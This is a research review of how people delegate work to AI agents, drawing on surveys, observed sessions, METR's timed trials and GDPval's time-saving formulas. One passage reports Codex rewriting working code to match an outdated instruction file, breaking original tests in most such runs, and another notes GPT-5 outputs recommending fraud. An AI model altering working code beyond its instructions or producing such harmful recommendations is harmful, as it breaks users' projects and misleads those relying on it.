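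| Area | Examples of tasks | Average, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking a trip, making a packing list | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language, coding | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes, checking for gas leaks | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions, budgeting | 2.07 |
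| Work | Preparing expense claims, reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Looking into symptoms, planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing, designing games | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

In mental health, 32% of answers were "none", twice the overall rate of 16%. Most of the other areas had similar averages, but opinions within some of them were divided. Personal finance, for example, had the second-highest share of people who wanted no automation (19%) and the third-highest share who wanted AI to do everything (17%).

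The question supposes an AI that can do the whole task, which removes much of the overhead of delegating. About a third of respondents still answered "none" or "a little", presumably because they had other reasons or did not believe the premise. Trust had by far the clearest link with the answers. A one-point increase in trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more automation. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with less automation, but this association was only about a sixth as large.

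Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted little or no automation why, offering choices such as how serious a mistake would be, how personal the task is and how much they enjoy doing it. They do not report how often people chose each one. None of the choices mentioned the time it would take to explain the task or check the result, which is the reason developers give most often, so the survey could have recorded that reason only from people who wrote it in.

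The survey also provides weaker evidence about paid work than its range of tasks suggests. Its work area combines expense claims, job applications, hiring, computer security and messages about pay, and too few people saw each task to allow comparisons between them. None of these surveys covers why an accountant might choose to do a reconciliation, or a lawyer a contract, rather than delegate it. The respondents were also probably keener on AI than most people, with 62% reporting a positive attitude towards it.

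The researchers conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In the written answers on how AI should do a task, however, only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override anything, while 48% asked it to perform the task or take an action. Nobody had asked them about approval at that point, so many may have taken it for granted, but it is just as possible that they did not think of checking.

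### What has changed at Anthropic since 2025

In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff used Claude in 59% of their work on average, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check. In the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, 0–20% is the lowest of five answers to the question about the year ahead, so that range also covers people who could fully delegate nothing. The answers were not anonymous, and the people most interested in Claude were probably more likely to respond.

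Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, whereas the 2025 respondents had reported a gain of 50%. Neither 2026 figure shows how much work people "fully delegate", since an engineer may still read every line that Claude writes.

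The tasks people keep for themselves seem to have changed. In 2025 the interviewees kept design. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, engineers supplied the goal and Claude could work out the method, while people still chose which problems mattered and which results to trust. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its account fits the earlier growth in design and planning work.

Estimates of output should be treated with more caution. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work, and the typical estimate was that it had doubled as of March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings of a gap between how much faster people feel they are with AI and how much faster they actually are. Anthropic also expects that its researchers'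 true gain was somewhat lower than they reported.

Customers think less of their work can be handed over. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports on an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users, but its headline overstates the result. About 33% thought AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said their entire job. So about half of users put the share at 30% or more, and only 18% put it at 60% or more.

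As staff delegate more work to AI agents, reading the agents' output becomes a problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only the agents that staff use interactively. Even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. That would cancel out much of the time saved, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead.

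### Less work, but tiring work

Individual developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported the same trade-off. Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of them, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this level of demand. The hardest parts were understanding code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and not knowing whether the result was correct and complete. Both findings could hold if agents take over the easier work and leave developers the harder work.

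Not everyone is free to go back to working by hand. One developer said the AI created more work than it saved because it added so many lines with each change, but "unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Under that pressure, checking the AI's work less is one of the few ways left to save time.

Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. This is the most direct evidence in these surveys that people accept weaker checks to save time. However, "sometimes" could mean once a year, and the statement also combines a behaviour with a reason, so developers who approve such code for other reasons couldn't answer it accurately. Agreement was somewhat more common among those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work (a correlation of 0.24) or to deal with approval requests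 and interruptions (0.22). These correlations are weak and don't show which came first.

When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered wanted more reliable work, 35% wanted to see what the agent does and why, 34% wanted firmer limits on what it may do, and 19% wanted to be able to contain or undo its mistakes. Better visibility would make checking easier. An easy way to undo a change makes skipping the check less risky, but only if someone eventually notices the error.

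### Approving actions without a close look

Developers who carefully check an agent's code do not necessarily check its permission prompts as carefully. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, such as reading secret files or using the internet. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

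The 61% is a broad measure because it includes developers who approve every web search without a close look but study every deletion. Quick approval can be sensible for familiar, harmless commands. It is harder to defend for reading secrets or other sensitive files, which 21% of developers often approved without a close look. Developers who inspect the changed lines in code were more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest this may be because the list of changes gives them something concrete to examine.

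Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

Developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to skip close review. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users hear of more incidents and also answer more prompts. Only 46 people were in the group that reported none, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

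Its cause is also uncertain. Developers who know the dangers may prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it, and so treat the prompts as a formality. Or careless approval may come first and lead to the incidents that people then know about. The 65 developers who work on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also more likely than others to approve most types of action without close review. This seems to conflict with the Microsoft survey, in which people who felt more responsible wanted to keep more control, although the two surveys asked different questions of different people. Wu and colleagues did not ask how many prompts each developer sees or which commands they had already allowed permanently, and this information can come only from logs of real approvals.

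## Observed work sessions: writing instructions and sharing context

Developers' survey answers can differ from how they actually work. Park and colleagues watched their 19 developers for about 40 minutes each, on tasks ranging from fixing order bugs in a trading system to adding sound effects to a game. The developers shared their screens, thought aloud, and afterwards drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent.

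Park and colleagues started from an older model by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. In that model, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the outcome. The researchers arrived at seven stages for coding agents: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, and update assets.

### One task through the seven stages

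One participant's task was to add a dashboard and a delete function to an application. The details below are hypothetical, but each step matches something participants did or described.

In the plan, the developer writes that users should be able to delete a project from the dashboard, that the program must ask for confirmation first, and that all existing tests must still pass. She asks the agent to criticise the draft and revises it. Her plan can also serve as the instruction because a coding agent can act on ordinary prose, whereas the supervisor of an industrial robot still has to translate a plan into commands. This saves a step, but people used to find gaps during that step because they had to settle every open point to write exact commands.

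While the agent works, she reads its messages (monitor) and notices that it has started redesigning the whole dashboard. She tells it to leave the layout alone, then turns to something else (wait). Participants alternated between monitoring and waiting. If they saw a fundamental problem, they stopped the agent and wrote a new plan.

When the agent finishes, all the tests pass. In review, she deletes a trial project and finds that she can't restore it. She had wanted users to be able to restore a project for 30 days, as they can elsewhere in the product, but she hadn't written that down. The plan allowed permanent deletion, and the tests missed the problem because they were based on the same plan. One participant explained that a plan can't include everything a developer intends, that the agent fills in the rest "by guessing", and that the guesses become visible only in review. Clarifying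 questions from the agent would help, but agents often fail to recognise that information is missing, according to earlier research cited in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026).

She explains the 30-day rule, and the agent changes the code (teach). The confirmation message still warns that deletion is permanent, so she rewrites that sentence herself (manual fix) and reviews the result again. Finally, she adds the 30-day rule to the project's instruction file (update assets), a stage participants often skipped.

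Watching 19 people can show which steps exist and how one leads to another, but not how common each step is or how many minutes it takes in ordinary work. The participants knew researchers were watching, which may have made them review more carefully than usual. They had also seen Sheridan's model before they drew their diagrams.

### When developers make the fix by hand

Participants stopped prompting when a change was simple, when they could make it faster themselves, or when they expected more prompting not to help. This follows from the break-even rule, because a developer who has reviewed the work and found the fault has already done much of what fixing it by hand requires, but would still have to explain the fault to the agent. So it can make sense to delegate a feature and then fix its last line by hand.

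Park and colleagues found the same reasoning in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. One developer made small edits by hand because they "would take longer to type into a prompt", and another found it less tiring to write the code than to keep asking for the same result. In the first 30 threads they analysed, only 40 of 1,114 relevant passages were about manual fixes, compared with 366 about review. But these counts reflect what people discuss, and people have little to write about a ten-second edit.

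Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers between August and October 2025 and surveyed 99 others. Nine of the 13 were working with an agent in areas they knew well, and all nine carefully reviewed every change it made. Four corrected the code by hand and five asked the agent to. One developer edited by hand to avoid "re-explaining everything later", while another prompted the agent to "keep everything in the chat context". Both wanted to explain less. A manual edit needs no explanation at the time, but it leaves the change and the reason for it out of the agent's conversation.

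Three developers on unfamiliar tasks exercised the "control" in the title without necessarily reading the agent's code. They watched its decisions, tried out the program, and in two cases refused packages it proposed installing. The remaining developer on an unfamiliar task wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. Developers also limited how much the agent did at once. Two had plans of 70 steps or more but never let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time, and the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

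In the survey, 33 respondents described agents as suitable for small or simple tasks, and only one disagreed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the break-even rule, because an agent can be suitable for a task without saving time on it. One respondent used agents even for one-line changes, as "a second set of eyes", spending time on instructions in return for a check of their own thinking. The researchers recruited respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so most were probably enthusiasts.

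### What expertise changes

People who know a subject well can give instructions that cover more work. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's prompt. Experts therefore also had more to check after each instruction.

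Experts succeeded more often too. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for everyone rated intermediate or higher. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the others in 91–92%. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5–7% of the others. Having a programming job mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

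The number of actions per prompt is fairly reliable because software can count actions. The evidence linking expertise to success is weaker because the two measures overlap. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by who corrected whom. Verified success required evidence such as a passing test, saved code or the user's confirmation. A user who asks for tests therefore looks more expert and leaves more evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value, date and subject, but this does not remove the overlap. The logs also don't show whether anyone used the result later, or how closely the user read it before accepting it.

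### Three ways to spend less time on supervision

People in the Reddit threads describe three ways to reduce the overhead. Park and colleagues selected the threads with the most passages about supervision, so these people probably think about it more than most developers do.

Some developers put more work into the plan. They list what the agent must not touch, ask a second model to find weaknesses in the draft, or have the agent interview them until nothing is unclear. They spend more time and computing on planning and less on watching and correcting the agent while it runs, which is partly why they plan this way. One reported that with a tight enough plan, the work could run in "literally one pass".

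Some people also check less afterwards. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 21 people who have agents work from a written specification. Agents drafted most of the specifications. Apart from those who make tools for this method, most interviewees read the specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Nearly all relied mainly on agent-written tests to verify the code, and only some also read it. "A thousand lines of changes in one operation, I'm not reading it," one said. A careful specification is supposed to make it safer to read less code, but that depends on someone having read the specification. The interviews show that some people work this way, but they don't measure how many do.

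Other developers on Reddit have additional agents do some of the supervision. One has an "advisor" agent examine the work and return it for correction until the advisor finds nothing wrong. Others use models from different companies, because each misses different problems, or run separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. This deliberately reduces how much the developers check themselves, but they have to set up the arrangement, decide when the loop should stop, and pay for more computing. Some still read the code after the agents have removed the obvious faults.

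*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes an extreme case with no human code review. Before any coding, an agent compared its own specification with the existing code in 14 sessions averaging 35 minutes, about eight hours in total. It made roughly 85 corrections, and the number of files to change grew from 110 to 160. The last session produced no further corrections, but the agent could still have misunderstood what the person wanted. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. In the delete function example, all three would have been based on permanent deletion.

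Developers also put recurring guidance into project instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active code repositories had at least one of these files. The files reduce the time spent explaining, but someone has to keep them up to date. Someone also still has to check the work, because a written rule only makes a fault less likely. An automated check can remove the need to look for a particular fault. One developer, tired of writing the same review comments, built a small program that runs every time and finds the fault automatically.

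### Whether instruction files improve the work

Experiments found that instruction files had little effect on how often agents succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from projects whose developers had written instruction files. AI-generated files slightly lowered the success rate, and the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%, but both differences could be due to chance. On average, the files increased computing costs by over 20%, because the agents followed the instructions and explored and tested more. The researchers recommend including only what an agent can't learn from the project's other documentation, such as unusual conventions.

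In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), Claude Code passed 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 59% without and 57% with one. Khatri suggests the effect was weak because, in the runs that came closest to passing, the agents had made design or coding mistakes that more information about the project would not have prevented. However, the study used only 17 tasks, and a test of that size would miss even a true difference of 30 percentage points more than 40% of the time.

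Files may save running time even when they don't improve success. When one project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full set less often, and its average time per run fell from about 45 minutes to 34. This result rests on five tasks, and Codex did not get faster. According to Khatri, an earlier experiment, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), also found shorter running times. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had two models rebuild five small program libraries from such files alone, and files with more kinds of information did not consistently produce better code.

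None of these experiments measured how much time instruction files save people in explaining tasks, which is the saving that matters most to them. The experiments also gave the agents fairly complete task descriptions, and Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI rewrite vague ones to make them precise. A developer on her own project might type "add a delete button" and rely on the file to supply the 30-day rule. So the experiments show that instruction files don't make agents much more capable, but the files could still reduce the time people spend explaining.

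Data on code quality are more favourable to instruction files. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied open-source projects before and after they adopted agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, code complexity rose by 53% in those without instruction files or similar settings and by 27% in those with them. The researchers acknowledge that teams that write such files may simply be more disciplined.

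In a separate sample of 441 company repositories, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams had never changed 73.8% of these instruction files after adding them. As the code changes, the files can become outdated and lead agents to make mistakes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the code used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex changed working code to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those 20 runs broke the project's original tests.

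One sentence in the user's personal instruction file, giving the existing code priority, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4% to 91%. The sentence also included an instruction to report every conflict, and the agents did so. This reduces the work of upkeep, but someone still has to read the reports and correct the file. Xu and Wu tested only cases in which the file was out of date. If a team had just adopted a new convention and not yet changed its code, the same sentence could make agents follow the old convention.

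### How detailed a specification should be

Some developers give the agent a rough goal and correct its output, while others write acceptance criteria, the conditions a result must meet, before the agent starts. An essay published by O'Reilly, a technical publisher, argues that a short prompt takes more work than it seems to, because in every round of correction someone has to read the output, compare it with the real goal and explain the difference.

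Suppose a short prompt takes 2 minutes to write, full criteria take 15, and each round of checking and correcting takes 8. The criteria take 13 extra minutes, so writing them saves time overall if it avoids at least two rounds. If the agent would have got the task right the first time with the short prompt, the criteria save no time. This may be why the people Agarwal and colleagues studied mostly skipped specifications for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts. In 266 open-source projects that use specifications, an estimated 82% of the specifications described new features.

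There is little evidence that more detail improves the result. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, bug fixes made up 11.8% of code changes in the third of projects with the best specifications, compared with 20.4% in the third with the worst. The projects with better specifications also had four times as many contributors, so they differed in more than their specifications. One team quoted by Agarwal and colleagues found that spec-driven development used two to three times as much computing as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote that they "couldn't prove it improved the code."

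Writing a specification may help mainly because it makes people decide what they want. Some people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said it had helped them in this way. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote out requirements before using a chatbot to code small tasks. The researchers could not separate the effect of the requirements' wording from that of planning and reflection, so they attribute the results to the whole activity. If the main benefit comes from thinking the task through, people lose much of it when an agent drafts the specification and nobody reads the draft closely.

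Longer specifications also go out of date sooner if they describe how to build something. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, 75% of the specifications with such detail included particulars such as function names, file paths or library versions, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. The O'Reilly essay recommends deleting the implementation instructions once the code exists, but keeping the reasons, limits and exclusions.

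The essay responds to the dispute by arguing that the right amount of detail depends on the work. It draws on experience rather than measurements, but its distinctions would also make sense outside software. A small, well-defined task needs a goal, a few examples, some exclusions and clear criteria. Predictable work, such as converting data from one format to another, justifies more detail because the criteria can become automatic tests. For open-ended work, such as comparing possible designs, the essay advises setting limits and leaving the outcome open. No automatic test can determine which design is best, so a person would still have to judge that even with longer instructions.

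## Timed experiments: when using AI saves time

To measure how much time AI saves, researchers have to time similar tasks done with and without it, because watching a developer use an agent doesn't show how long the work would have taken otherwise. They also have to assign AI to tasks at random, because developers would otherwise choose it for the tasks that suit it. METR has run two trials like this, both on real work from open-source software projects.

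### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed bug fixes, features and other tasks they meant to do anyway, split up anything longer than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far less capable than later models.

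Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for that using the developers' own forecasts. Developers reported their own times, which is a weakness, but the lengths of their screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown.

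The researchers also labelled recordings of 74 tasks, noting what the developer was doing about every ten seconds. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for its output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

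On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, those shares come to about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without any review, the task would still take about 108 minutes, so reading the AI's output doesn't seem to explain the whole slowdown. These estimates are rough because the shares come from only 44 recordings, and the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, although some of that is checking too.

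Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI and so probably used it too much.
- They knew their code very well. The slowdown was larger on kinds of task they had done before and on tasks they could do from memory.
- The projects were large and old, with over a million lines of code on average, and developers reported that AI did worse in such surroundings.
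- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code.
- Much of the context existed only in the developers' heads.

As an example of the last problem, one developer described a line of code that had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility". The model lacked this context, and he found such context very hard to put into a prompt. Another developer, who had never used Git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when code changes), estimated that AI saved him three hours on them.

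These causes match the terms of the break-even rule. The tasks were short and the developers quick at them, so there was little time to save, while the missing context made instructions long and failures frequent. The researchers could not test each cause separately with much confidence, and they warn against relying on any single one, but the combination makes the trial close to a worst case for delegating. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, developers were 56% and 21% faster with AI, but they were working on coding tasks set by researchers, and none had five years of knowledge about the code.

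The trial is also only partly about agents, because developers used Cursor's agent features in 55% of the tasks where they could use AI. In 16% of the labelled recordings they chose not to prompt a model at all, and evidently they should have done so more often.

### Feeling faster

The developers took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

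The same developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, but not whether AI would save time. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. They may have mistaken less effort for less time. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. But others noticed no difference in effort, and the researchers classify this explanation as uncertain.

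An error of that size matters when people decide what to delegate. In Huang and colleagues' model, delegation became harmful when workers overrated the AI's success rate by only five percentage points. The error also affects how to interpret the surveys. The 59% of developers who say they keep a task because doing it by hand is faster or easier are describing how they decide, and the trial shows that developers can badly misjudge which way is faster.

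Impressions were even more favourable in METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, where the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. They put the gain in value for March 2025, in the middle of the first trial, at 1.3 times. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Nobody timed the respondents, so these findings don't show how far off the typical answer is in 2026.

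### The second trial and the tasks developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they no longer trusted the method.

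| | Change in time when developers could use AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference. The change among the returning developers is large, but there were only ten of them. According to METR (2026), AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but the data are "only very weak evidence" for how much.

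The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have been randomly assigned to work without it on half their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

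Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 23%. If she withholds two of the four high-saving tasks from the trial, the measured saving falls to about 16%. If she withholds all four, it falls to 5%. Both measurements are correct for the tasks she submitted, but they understate the saving across all ten. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

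The held-back tasks make the average saving unreliable, but they are useful evidence of what developers prefer to delegate. Developers gave up possible pay by holding these tasks back, whereas people who state a preference in a survey give up nothing. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take him 20 by hand. At $50 an hour, such a task would have paid him $1,000 if it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and he preferred not to risk it. The break-even rule predicts that people will delegate large tasks like these, where the expected saving is large. The tasks left in the trial were those that developers could accept doing either way. Many of them were presumably nearer the break-even point, so a small measured saving is not surprising.

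It is less clear how far to take this, because METR counted the developers who held tasks back, not the tasks, and the 20-hour example is one person's account. The choice to hold a task back also reflects the time developers expected to save, and the first trial gives good reason to distrust such expectations. But someone who expected to save 18 hours out of 20 could be far off and still save time. Time was also not the only motive. Another participant compared doing too much "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which sounds more like dislike of the work than a calculation of time saved.

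If developers do recognise the tasks on which AI helps, AI should save more time where they predicted a larger saving. A blogger writing as TFD (2026) tested this on METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, by 12% where the developer had predicted beforehand that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the remaining tasks.

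That only weakly supports the idea that people hand over roughly the right tasks. TFD chose the one-hour limit after trying others, partly because it produced a bigger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty. Also, only a task longer than an hour can have a predicted saving of an hour, so the 12% could reflect the size of the tasks rather than the developers' judgement. TFD then estimated that the average would be about 20% if half of all tasks were missing and those resembled the most favourable ones in the data. No one can check that assumption without data on the missing tasks, and TFD offers the number only as a rough indication of how much the selection could matter.

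### One fixed task for everyone

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, so that participants have no tasks to hold back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design from the end of November. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

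Every participant had AI, so the result measures the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one. It can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, and it doesn't show how long the task would take by hand. The task is also unusually well suited to delegation. Its purpose can be stated in one sentence, and anyone can run the script to see whether it is faster, so writing the instructions and doing much of the checking should take little time.

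The pilot does measure time better than the earlier trials did. Its eight hours count active human work rather than elapsed time, and active work is what matters for delegation overhead once an agent can run alone for long stretches.

### Trying, reviewing and redoing in office work

METR's trials don't cover the office work of accountants, nurses or lawyers. OpenAI's *GDPval* covers such work, using tasks from 44 occupations. Nobody did the same task with and without AI, so the paper combines separately measured times and success rates to estimate what would happen if an expert followed a particular routine.

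In the simplest routine, the expert has the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's running time, R the expert's review time, H the time by hand, and w the share of cases in which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. For GPT-5, w was 39% and M about 4.5 minutes, which gives

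4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The expert saves 44 minutes out of 404, so the work goes 1.12 times as fast. Doing the task costs $361 in wages and reviewing it costs $86, while a run of GPT-5 costs less than a dollar. Overall, using the model cuts the cost by a similar factor, 1.18.

The expert could also have the model retry until the result is good. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, or about 291 minutes with GPT-5.

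| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speedup with no review | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A try with GPT-5 takes the expert M + R, or about 113 minutes, and saves 404 minutes with probability w, so it is worth making only if w is above 113/404, or about 28%. Repeated tries therefore help with o4-mini, which is just above that threshold, but increase the time lost with GPT-4o. *GDPval* notes that this calculation slightly underrates the models, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and review the next attempt faster.

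Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. That figure is correct, but it leaves out the time needed for review. An expert who reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the failures saves 44 minutes, compared with about 400 for one who sends it off unread, and this difference makes it tempting to skip the review.

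Later models have narrowed that gap but not closed it. The best model matched or beat the experts in roughly 74% of cases, according to the poster for the 2026 conference version of *GDPval*, though the conference paper keeps the old table. The 74% includes ties, while the w in the table counts only wins, but a result as good as an expert's hardly needs redoing. Using 74% in the formula, with the other times unchanged, gives about 219 minutes and a speedup of 1.85 times. The careful expert now saves 185 minutes, while the careless one still saves about 400.

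Up-to-date figures for the strongest models are hard to find. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article on the model's test scores (2026). Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* covers newer models on these tasks but ranks them by Elo, a rating built from head-to-head comparisons, which can't simply replace w.

Other evidence suggests that w is lower when the tasks come from a real workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Part of the difference may be because GDPval's prompts contain the full context of each task, while tasks inside an organisation seldom come with it.

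The review time is the least certain number in the formula. It comes from graders who were new to the task and compared at least two pieces of work, so someone who had set the task and had only one result to read would probably need less than 109 minutes. However, the formula also assumes that the review always gives the right verdict, and two graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When new experts looked at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they judged the model's version better in 23% of their ratings. So even a review of nearly two hours leaves a good deal of doubt about whether the work needs redoing, at least where quality is partly a matter of taste.

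The formula also treats all failures alike. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Because the formula only averages minutes, it leaves out the harm such a result would do if nobody caught it.

### What the clock leaves out

Waiting took up only 4% of developers' time in the first METR trial, and GPT-5's running time was negligible. Agents now work for much longer at a stretch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a set of simulated computer tasks, down from 75 for its predecessor. If an expert watched for all 40 minutes, the 219 minutes in the calculation above would become about 254. If she did something else, she would lose little time to the wait, and whether the agent saved her anything would depend on what she did in the meantime.

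In the second trial, some developers worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran and then couldn't say how long either had taken, which made the recorded times unreliable. Suppose three tasks take two hours each by hand. With three agents running side by side, each task takes three hours from start to finish but only 40 minutes of the developer's attention. Each task therefore takes 50% longer to finish, but she gets six hours' work done with two hours of attention. Attention time is closer to what delegation overhead means, though it leaves out the time she loses switching between agents.

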